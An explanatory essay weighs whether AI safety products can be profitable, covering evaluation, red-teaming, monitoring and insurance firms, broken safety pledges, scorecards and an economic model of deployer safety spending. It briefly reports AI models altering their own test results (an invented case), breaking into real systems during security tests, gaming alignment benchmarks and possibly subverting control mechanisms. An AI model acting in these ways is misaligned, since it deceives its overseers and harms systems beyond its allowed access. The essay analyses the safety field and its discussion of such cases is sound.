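# AI safety as a market opportunity: can the gap between stated intentions and practice be turned into profit?

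## The argument that safety is a market opportunity

Some investors, founders and researchers see AI safety as a business opportunity. They argue that the companies that build and use AI do less to prevent harm than they say they intend to, and that a firm can profit by solving the problems this leaves. They hope these profits will attract more money and people than charity or public funds could supply, and that AI will become safer as a result.

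AI safety covers everyday failures, such as a chatbot that reveals one customer's records to another, and extreme risk, which is the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, up to the loss of human control over it. A developer is a company that builds and trains AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer uses a developer's model in its own products or work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The safety gap is the difference between what a developer or deployer says it intends to do about safety and what it does. A safety product is a tool or service sold to prevent, detect, measure or insure against harm from AI systems.

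In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access to the company's work that an employee has. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four outside organisations that would examine its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot programme appears much more restrictive than the pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but found the terms short of what Altman had promised. He also remarked that Goodfire's share of the work looked a lot like a contract job. Goodfire, a private company, thus appears to have gained a customer through a programme that only partly fulfilled OpenAI's pledge.

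### Who sells and who might buy

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a demanding example, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Most deployers need simpler tests of whether a new version of a model still answers their customers as the old one did. Eric Ho, an entrepreneur who published a list of ideas for safety companies in December 2023, proposed software that would generate and manage such tests.

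The Israeli firm Alice red-teams models, meaning it deliberately attacks them, for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release, as Dina reported in *Schwartz* (2026). Its researchers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. After a model is released, the companies that deploy it run their own simulated attacks to find data leaks.

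Monitoring software records what a model does in use and alerts a person when something looks wrong. A company that lets an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) work on its software would want to know about a problem before the agent deletes a database. Guardrails go further and block the unwanted input, output or action. Apart's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a survey of the field by a research organisation, gives the example of Lakera Guard, which screens AI applications' traffic for prompt injections and harmful content. Ho had in mind a stricter kind of guardrail for agents, a framework that fixes in advance which actions an agent may take in each situation.

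Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Goodfire sells a platform for this. Its researchers traced unwanted behaviour in open models from the research institute Ai2 back to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that preserved the other gains from training.

An audit checks a company or a system against a list of requirements, and a certificate shows others that it passed. Testing, auditing and certifying make up assurance, which lets other people rely on claims about an AI system. Ho expected deployers to need audits as much as developers do, because a deployer that retrains a model for its own purposes can easily remove the developer's safeguards. Insurance pays for losses when something goes wrong, so insurers have a reason to ask for evidence of safety first. The investor Geoff Ralston notes in *How profits can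 drive AI safety* that the AI Underwriting Company is developing insurance standards for agents.

Developers are the obvious customers, but there are few of them. Ho thought their demand for red-teaming and evaluation made a small market in which each customer might pay a great deal. There are far more deployers. Insurers could buy test results to help price their policies. Governments might buy too. *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a Barcelona company that wants to sell agent security to European banks and governments looking for a non-American supplier. Apart adds regulators, who need ways to check compliance at scale, and states that want assurance that other states are not misusing models.

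### How the argument developed

The argument grew out of a complaint about the shortage of grants for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?* (2023) said that funders could support only a small share of the projects they liked, and that many researchers earned a fraction of a commercial salary. It proposed selling audits, red-teaming and help with aligning models, but warned that the alignment help might improve only surface behaviour and give buyers a false sense of security.

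The replies were mixed. One reader objected that the profitable parts of alignment are not the parts that people worried about the big picture need to work on. Another had spent three months exploring an interpretability company, but a venture capital firm and Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies and trains their founders, both said the ideas were not far enough along. This reader also hadn't found an ideal first customer, since someone who gets a bad answer from a language model can often just run it again.

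Ho's list appeared in December of the same year. He had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and had left it out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI. He argued that venture capital would let a safety company grow faster than donations would, though any one company would probably fail. Venture capital investors buy shares in young companies, knowing that most will fail and hoping that a few will earn enough to cover the losses. Based on finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed that risk and compliance would make up a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI. On that guess, sellers of risk and compliance products would receive $5 billion to $9 billion of every $100 billion that companies spend on AI. He advised founders to incorporate as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires it to weigh a stated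 public purpose against profit.

Ho also expected that many startups would have to start with the short-term problems their customers already had, and that this would position them to tackle long-term risks later. Much of the argument depends on this expectation, but he gave no example of a company that had made that move, and he acknowledged that most of what monitoring customers would look for is mundane.

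He then co-founded Goodfire, which he runs, according to *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* by Work-Bench, a venture firm that backed both of his companies. The market for interpretability has changed since investors turned the 2023 reader away. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026), Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire rejected the idea of a sale, according to the account Mowshowitz relays. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is good evidence that OpenAI wants the technology, but weaker evidence that Goodfire's sales cover its costs.

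AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, called for many more alignment-driven startups. It argued mainly that a company working on one small part of the alignment problem gets feedback from customers fairly soon, while a researcher working on the whole problem may not know for years whether they are making progress. AE Studio expected most such companies to fail and a few to matter enormously.

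Ralston, president of Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022, brought the argument to mainstream venture capital. In April 2025 he launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which makes first investments of $100,000, as McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. *Accelerating Safely* lists what he hoped to back, from information security and interpretability tools to early warning of new pathogens and software for negotiating treaties. In an essay of late 2025, Ralston wrote that "safety" had become a dirty word in parts of Silicon Valley, and that the way to change minds was to make it profitable. He argued that safety creates the trust an industry needs to grow. An estimated five billion passengers boarded aircraft in a year, he wrote, because decades of careful work had made flying feel routine. He drew the same lesson from cybersecurity.

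The comparison with aviation only partly supports Ralston's argument. People fly because they trust aircraft, but governments certify those aircraft and investigate crashes, so the history of aviation is weak evidence of whether anyone will pay for safety where no law requires it. His fund's holdings also differ considerably in their relevance to extreme risk, though it is easy to imagine a buyer for each. Besides the AI Underwriting Company, they include Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where an AI computation takes place, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against digital attacks.

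The fullest statement of the argument is *AI safety needs startups* (2026), which Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes wrote for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety and helps founders start companies. They concede that markets are bad at pricing safety, because without regulation companies push risks onto society. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so that buyer and seller have little reason to avoid it. Mawby and Landes still think for-profit companies may be the best vehicle for safety. Investors put roughly $190 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, by the estimate they cite, and one startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. A company can also learn from its revenue whether anybody wants its work. Once safety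 is something a company can buy, an executive can treat it as an ordinary budget decision, and a government can require it.

BlueDot also argues against working only on developers' models, using card fraud as an analogy. A bank releases the money, but shops, payment processors and card networks all have chances to stop the fraud earlier. A request to an AI application likewise passes through several companies' software, and each company could add a check, which makes it a potential customer.

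*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) argues that companies rarely act on safety for ethical reasons, but do respond to lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the fear of losing staff. Marius Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) argues that some products can both earn a profit and make very advanced AI safer. Most people who make the argument have a stake in it. Ho was about to start a company, Ralston runs a fund, Mawby is building a safety startup, and Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, was becoming a public benefit corporation as he wrote. They know the trade better than outsiders do, but they also need to convince investors and recruits.

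### The seven premises

None of these writers lays out the argument step by step. A product can earn a profit and make the world safer only if seven things are true.

1. Developers and deployers do less on safety than they say they intend to.
2. A product could close part of that gap.
3. Someone will pay more for the product than it costs to provide.
4. The seller keeps enough of the value it creates to reward its investors.
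5. Buyers can tell good products from bad ones.
6. What earns a profit also lowers the risk that matters.
7. The investment brings about safety that would not have come anyway.

The second premise can fail even where the first plainly holds, because some gaps consist of decisions that a company has not made. Altman's pledge is an example. OpenAI decides who sees its models and records, so no tool on the market could have supplied the missing access.

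The third premise depends on the difference between need and demand. There is a need when a harm is worth preventing, but there is demand only when someone is able and willing to pay to prevent it. Externalities make demand smaller than need, since the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are mostly not the people who sign the contract. Even supporters of the idea say current demand is low. A founder at the startup Andon Labs calls the AI safety market very small, but predicts that it will grow a lot and points out that venture capital exists for such long-term bets.

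The fourth premise is separate from the third because a product can sell and still disappoint its investors. Ho warned that a company selling evaluations would compete with non-profits that do the work for free, and that a company selling monitoring would face established software firms such as Datadog, which already have the customers. The fifth premise matters because safety may be a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A deployer that buys a guardrail and suffers no disaster does not learn whether the guardrail worked. If buyers cannot tell, a seller of cheap, useless tools may prosper while the maker of a good one goes out of business.

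All of the premises must hold for the same product. If one company's monitoring software makes money and another organisation's evaluations prevent harm, that does not show that any single product does both. Each added premise also lowers the odds. If, for illustration, each premise has a four-in-five chance of holding once those before it hold, the first five hold together about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and all seven about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). One success in three is acceptable to a venture investor, but someone who gives up a grant programme or a research career for a safety company should care about the one-in-five chance.

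### Profit without benefit, and benefit without profit

Premises 1 to 5 concern profit. Premises 6 and 7 concern benefit, and neither group implies the other.

Ho wrote that language-model monitoring "will clearly exist as a software business", with several startups and some large incumbents already competing for it. That is encouraging for investors, but it gives people who want to lower risk a reason to hesitate, because a product that is sure to exist doesn't need their money. An investment's additionality is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without it, and in a crowded market it may be close to zero. BlueDot replies that obvious gaps can stay open for years, and gives the example of Stripe, founded in 2010, which made online card payments easy for programmers long after companies could first process them. Mawby and Landes add that even a product that is bound to come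 might do a great deal of good by coming six months sooner.

Work can also improve safety without making a profit. A non-profit that tests a developer's models for free may find a dangerous flaw and earn nothing from it. Research whose results anyone can copy may help every developer but leave its author with nothing to sell.

Ralston writes that some of the gravest dangers "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and he names existential threats from misaligned systems, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and the breakdown of a society that no longer agrees on what is real. He calls for public investment, international cooperation and sustained research to address them. So the best-known investor in the field asserts the premises about profit with confidence, but asserts the sixth premise only for a range of lesser harms. He still sees some role for companies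 in addressing the gravest dangers, since he lists tools for better alignment among the things his fund would like to invest in, but he doubts that customers' money alone would pay for enough of them.

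## What the gap between stated intentions and practice consists of

A fairly careful company that promised a great deal can have a larger safety gap than a company with poor practices that promised nothing, because the gap is measured against each company's own promises. For anyone hoping to sell a remedy, the cause of a gap matters more than its size. A company may lack the means to do what it intends, may not want to do it enough, or may fear that rivals would overtake it if it acted alone.

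### One company, three causes

Corvane, an invented developer, has announced that it will check everything its AI agents do inside the company and hold back any model it catches cheating. The agents take two million actions a day. A reviewer can check about 1,000, so Corvane would need 2,000 reviewers. It has 20, which is enough to check only one action in a hundred. A product that accurately picked out the most suspicious one per cent of actions could close most of this gap, because the reviewers would then read the 20,000 that most need checking.

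Now suppose such software is on sale and Corvane can afford it. Its executives made the promise under pressure from a senator's questions, and its engineers complain that monitoring slows them down. Nobody orders the software, so Corvane will not do what it said. A cheaper or less irritating monitor might win over a reluctant manager, but a seller cannot make a company want to use it.

Finally, suppose that Corvane installs the monitor, and it catches a new model altering its own test results. Retraining would take three months. The executives want to retrain, but a rival will release a similar model next month, and they expect a delay to cost $400 million in contracts. They would wait if the rival had to wait too, but they won't do it alone, so Corvane releases the model even though the monitor worked.

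A company adopts a safety measure only if *B* > *C* + *R*, where *B* is what the measure is worth to the company, *C* is the cost of carrying it out, and *R* is the business the company would lose to rivals that skip it. A safety product lowers *C*, so it closes the gap directly where *C* is the obstacle, but it does little where *B* is close to zero or *R* is very large. A product can affect *R* indirectly. If rivals agreed to adopt the measure together, a reliable way to check that they complied would make the agreement safer to join, but somebody has to make the agreement first.

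No seller could have filled the gap between OpenAI's best-known broken promise and its practice, because OpenAI controlled the computing power and chose to use it for other things. In July 2023 the company promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share. The episode is too old to be much evidence of the company's practice today. Most safety promises, unlike this one, contain no number, which makes it much harder to tell whether a company has broken them.

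### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have graded developers on safety. Only some of the grades compare what a company does with what it said it would do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the safety gap. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as red-teaming their models and reporting what the models can do. The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

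The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. Security firms looking for customers can't tell from these scores how many of the companies lack protection. A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. The researchers also point out that some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own.

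The most recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The institute gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

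| Developer | Overall score | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | F | F |

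Existential safety, which here means being prepared for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, is the weakest domain across the industry. But the experts graded companies against an absolute standard, not against their own promises. They found that Mistral's leaders play down the most serious risks and sometimes dismiss them. A company with that attitude can earn an F for existential safety without breaking any promise about it. Two of the indicators also give companies credit for something other than safe practice. One covers answering the institute's survey, and the other covers endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much these two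 indicators affected the results.

The reviewers' comments are more helpful than the grades for finding particular gaps. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using a model widely for some time. OpenAI could fix that by changing its schedule. The reviewers also noted that almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some outside testers take payment from the developers they test. An assurance firm could sell more reviews, but if the developer pays for them, the conflict of interest remains.

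Another comment shows how much the scorecards depend on what companies publish. The reviewers found that no developer had run human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm, on the models they assessed. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that his company had seen concerning results in such trials for biology. Both may be right, since the index covered only certain models and its reviewers stopped collecting evidence in June.

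### Weak promises and dropped promises

In a safety framework, a developer states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish one. Eight of them had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the eight was the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Future of Life Institute found that it still had no framework in the summer of 2026. Inability is a poor explanation for the missing frameworks, because writing one takes staff time but no new technology, and twelve companies managed it.

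Existing frameworks promise rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure the companies' stated intentions, so a company could score 18% and still keep every promise it had made. Vague wording also hides gaps between intentions and practice, because it is often impossible to tell from the text whether a company has kept a commitment.

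The same researchers calculated that a company that copied every leading practice from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Copying a written commitment is easier than carrying it out, but because at least one company has already adopted each practice, the result suggests that much of the weakness in the frameworks comes from a lack of will.

The Seoul signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four of the largest signatories have since loosened that kind of promise. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary. Under the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response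 to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its earlier commitment to pause, and Meta has weakened its own.

All this looks like fear of rivals, and the companies describe it that way. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but no company offered to go first. The conditions were that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

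A company can also use its rivals as a convenient excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it dares not act or doesn't want to. Its attitude to regulation gives some indication, because a company held back only by competitors should welcome a law that binds it and its rivals alike. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an argument on this point between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed ways in which Anthropic's conduct fell short of its stance on safety, including dropping its commitment to pause and sharing with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

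Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when that was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also defended the strategy behind these choices, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best, so falling behind would make AI less safe. The argument is coherent, but it can justify dropping almost any promise that puts the company at a disadvantage, and the company that benefits also judges when it applies.

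Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts in favour of Amodei's account, but the draft bill counts against it. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Fear of rivals is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a company may also oppose a law because it is badly drafted or does not bind foreign competitors.

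Developers do sometimes accept a loss on their own. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, after a series of incidents in 2026 in which models misbehaved. So *R* is not always large enough to prevent action, at least when the alternative is another embarrassing incident.

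### A closer look at Anthropic

Most of the scorecards rely on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic has let outsiders see more. It publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from its own models, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed parts of them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. Anthropic could make both improvements with its existing staff.

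In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples left out of the public version of the report convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

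The review was fairly brief and rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, which makes the criticism more credible. Wang and colleagues warned that a company may do more than it discloses, but the finding about monitoring shows that a company with an unusually good record of disclosure was doing less than its disclosures implied. The true gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the scorecards suggest.

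Two weeks later METR published a deeper investigation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the evidence behind such judgements is still secret. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition thus limits how much a developer will reveal about its safety, even when it says it wants to inform the public.

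Of these findings, weak monitoring most supports premise 2, that a product could close part of the gap, because firms already sell monitoring. A better product might help if the monitoring was weak because of poor detection, but not if it was weak because of a decision to leave some of the models' work unmonitored.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the same document, describes a clearer case of inability. Anthropic had built classifiers, models that screen for dangerous content, and wanted them to work, but it disclosed in that document that it had failed to notice a gap in them for eleven months. An outside firm that tested the classifiers every week might well have found the gap sooner.

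Buying from outside can also create gaps. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's testing environment. The company blamed these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better tools could catch a misconfigured environment, but the two faults are much harder to fix. Anthropic had described both in earlier publications and had still not fixed them.

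Developers sometimes fall short of their stated intentions because they don't know how to meet them, and a seller may know no more than they do. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them. A firm that sold a certificate of alignment today would be certifying something that nobody yet knows how to establish. Premise 2 is most plausible when somebody has already solved the problem and the developer has been too busy or understaffed to apply the solution.

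### What deployers say they do

Deployers make fewer public promises than developers, so researchers usually ask them which risks they recognise and which they are acting on. More organisations are adopting policies for the responsible use of AI, but this work is not keeping pace with deployment, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field.

In a 2023 survey, the consultancy McKinsey asked respondents which risks of generative AI their organisation considered relevant and which it was working to mitigate. Among the 913 whose organisations had adopted AI, 56% said inaccuracy was considered relevant and 32% said their organisation was working on it. For cybersecurity, the figures were 53% and 38%. McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries suggests that companies have since become more active, with respondents' organisations managing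 an average of four AI risks, up from two in 2022. Even so, about half of the respondents at organisations using AI said it had already done some harm there, most often through inaccuracy.

Few surveys ask why a risk goes unmanaged. McKinsey and the AI Index did so for the index's 2025 edition, surveying more than 750 business leaders in 38 countries. About half named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI. Sellers of AI safety would hope for this answer, since it suggests that companies are unable rather than unwilling to manage the risks. But managers can more easily admit that their staff need training than that the company doesn't care, and no one has checked the answers against what the companies did.

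These surveys fit the definition of a safety gap only loosely. A manager who considers a risk relevant has not said that the company intends to reduce it. One person answers for a whole organisation, and "working to mitigate" could mean anything from writing a memo to running a monitoring system. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when companies believe they have more work to do.

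The 24-point gap between 56% and 32% does not show how many companies would become customers. A company worried about inaccurate answers can tell its staff to check them, wait for the developer to release a better model, or decide that it can tolerate the cost of the errors. In each case, it can report the same worry in a survey without buying anything.

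## When an unmet need becomes paying demand

Whether a worried company becomes a customer depends mostly on how large the harm is and how much of it the company itself would suffer.

Suppose a deployer's chatbot causes an expected loss of $1 million a year, and a tool that costs $100,000 a year would cut the loss by a fifth. The tool would prevent $200,000 of losses a year, twice its price. But if the deployer bears only 30% of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the tool would save the deployer only $60,000, so it doesn't buy. If it bears 60%, the tool would save it $120,000, so it buys. The need is the same in both cases, but there is demand only in the second. At this price, the deployer will buy only if it bears more than half of the loss.

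The seller could also lower the price. At $50,000, even the deployer that bears 30% would buy, and the seller would still profit if the tool cost less than that to provide. Premise 3, that someone will pay more for the product than it costs to provide, therefore fails only where the buyer's own gain is smaller than the seller's cost. Software has an advantage over expert labour here because an extra copy of a finished program costs very little.

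### Who bears the loss

In a catastrophe, a company's share of the loss may be tiny, because it cannot lose more than it owns. For example, a developer worth $1 billion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. A tool that cut this chance by a fifth would save the world an expected $20 million a year, but it would be worth only $200,000 a year to the developer, which can lose only its $1 billion. The leading developers are worth far more, but a catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for.

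An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, applied this reasoning to human extinction. The expert wrote that developers could make trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but would not be liable for the casualties if it led to extinction. The expert concluded that developers will hurry and spend too little on safety. This is one person's argument, not a finding of the survey, but the arithmetic above supports it.

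The same problem affects much smaller harms. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, describes it as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is spread thinly over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. If somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers, but the company that built the system may lose nothing. The report also counts the pressure to keep up with rivals as a market failure.

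Some of the harm comes back to the company. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists four ways this can happen: lost revenue, a damaged reputation, fines and successful lawsuits. Fines and lawsuits depend on the law, which can raise a buyer's share of a loss without changing the harm. The threat of lost revenue or a damaged reputation can create demand even without a law, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that the fear of losing users' trust might give companies more reason to invest than short-term competition implies. But customers can punish a company only for harm they hear about and can trace to it. Concern for reputation therefore gives companies the least reason to prevent the diffuse, delayed and untraceable harms that worry Bengio and colleagues.

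### A model of what deployers will buy

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety a market would produce if every company in it cared only about profit. In this market, one developer supplies a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in four stages.

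1. The developer decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. It bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much more safety training to pay for, using data suited to its own business.
4. The deployers compete. Each chooses how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy all of it.

Each company looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves the last stage first and works backwards. In the basic model, only deployers face penalties and lose reputation when accidents happen. The developer invests in safety because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

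Each unit that a deployer sells costs it *a* + *b*/(*k* + n^ρ)^β. The first term, *a*, covers production and the accident costs that no amount of training would remove. The second term covers the accidents that training can prevent. It shrinks as the companies invest more, but each addition saves less than the one before, and the deployer stops when the next addition would cost more than it saves. This gives Tsoy's rule for how much a deployer invests:

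k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k* | The deployer's own safety investment, counted in training examples |
| k_m | The total amount of safety training the deployer wants its model to have |
| n | The developer's investment, on a scale that starts at 1 for a model with no extra safety training |
| ρ | How well the developer's training carries over to the deployer's task, between 0 and 1 |
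| β | How quickly accidents fall as training increases |
| b | The deployer's cost from preventable accidents, per unit sold, before any extra training |
| A | How much profit the deployer loses when its cost per unit rises by one |
| λ | The price the deployer pays for each training example |

A deployer thus buys only enough safety to bring the developer's level up to k_m, and buys nothing if the developer has already reached it.

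Suppose that β is 1 and *bA*/λ is 100. Then the total k_m is √100, or 10. If ρ is 0.5 and the developer has invested 16, its work is worth √16, or 4, to each deployer, and each deployer invests another 6. Now suppose the accident cost *b* doubles, as it roughly would if the deployer's share of the losses rose from 30% to 60%. The total k_m rises to 14.1. In Tsoy's model the developer does not respond to *b* as long as deployers are still adding their own investment, so each deployer's investment rises from 6 to 10.1. Preventable accidents fall by 29%.

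### Rivalry among deployers and a developer that holds back

Competing deployers may invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the deployer but not for the industry as a whole. With sixteen deployers selling fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale of 0 to 1), each would aim for a total safety investment of 10, although about 4 would maximise the industry's profit.

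This is good news for anyone selling safety tools to deployers, but deployers can invest more than is best for profits and still invest too little for the people whom accidents hurt. Competition also reduces the profits that make a deployer's sales worth protecting, and Tsoy finds that adding more deployers lowers the total investment that each one aims for.

The developer has the opposite problem, because its safety work benefits every deployer but it receives only part of that benefit through its fees. The size of that part depends on its bargaining power, φ, the fraction of the gain from each deal that goes to the developer. If the developer charges a flat subscription and deployers are still topping up, it invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would be best for the industry, ignoring the lower limit of 1 on *n*. With φ and ρ both at 0.5, that is 0.5², or a quarter. Tsoy finds that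 the developer invests even less if it charges by the token, the small unit of text in which developers usually measure use.

If a training example costs the developer and the sixteen deployers the same, the developer goes up to 16 examples, although 64 would be best for the industry. The final products are no less safe, because the deployers make up the difference and reach 10 either way, but money is wasted. The developer pays for 15 examples beyond its starting point and the deployers for 6 each, which makes 111 in all. If the developer went up to 64, its work would be worth 8 to each deployer, each would add only 2, and the total would fall to 95 examples. The deployers would gladly pay for this together, but each of them bargains separately.

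This leaves an opening for a safety company, which could do once the work that sixteen deployers each pay for separately. Tsoy's model has no such company, but a cheaper tool would lower λ, the price of a deployer's own safety work. If λ halves, k_m again rises to 14.1. But the developer's work is then worth less to its customers, so the developer cuts its investment from 16 to 4. Each deployer doubles its purchases, from 6 to 12.1, at half the price, so its spending barely changes. The final products are safer, but some of the safety company's work replaces work that the developer would have done.

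Demand can also disappear as the developer grows. With forty deployers and the other numbers unchanged, the developer would find it worthwhile to supply all 10 itself, and the deployers would buy nothing.

Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risk. The main welfare measure adds companies' profits to customers' gains from the products, but does not subtract the harm accidents do to customers. In an appendix, Tsoy subtracts this harm and finds that the best level of investment could be higher or lower than under the main measure. It could be lower because safer models cut companies' costs, which leads them to produce more and so cause more accidents. Tsoy also assumes that deployers are alike and that the AI model does not let one drive the others out of business.

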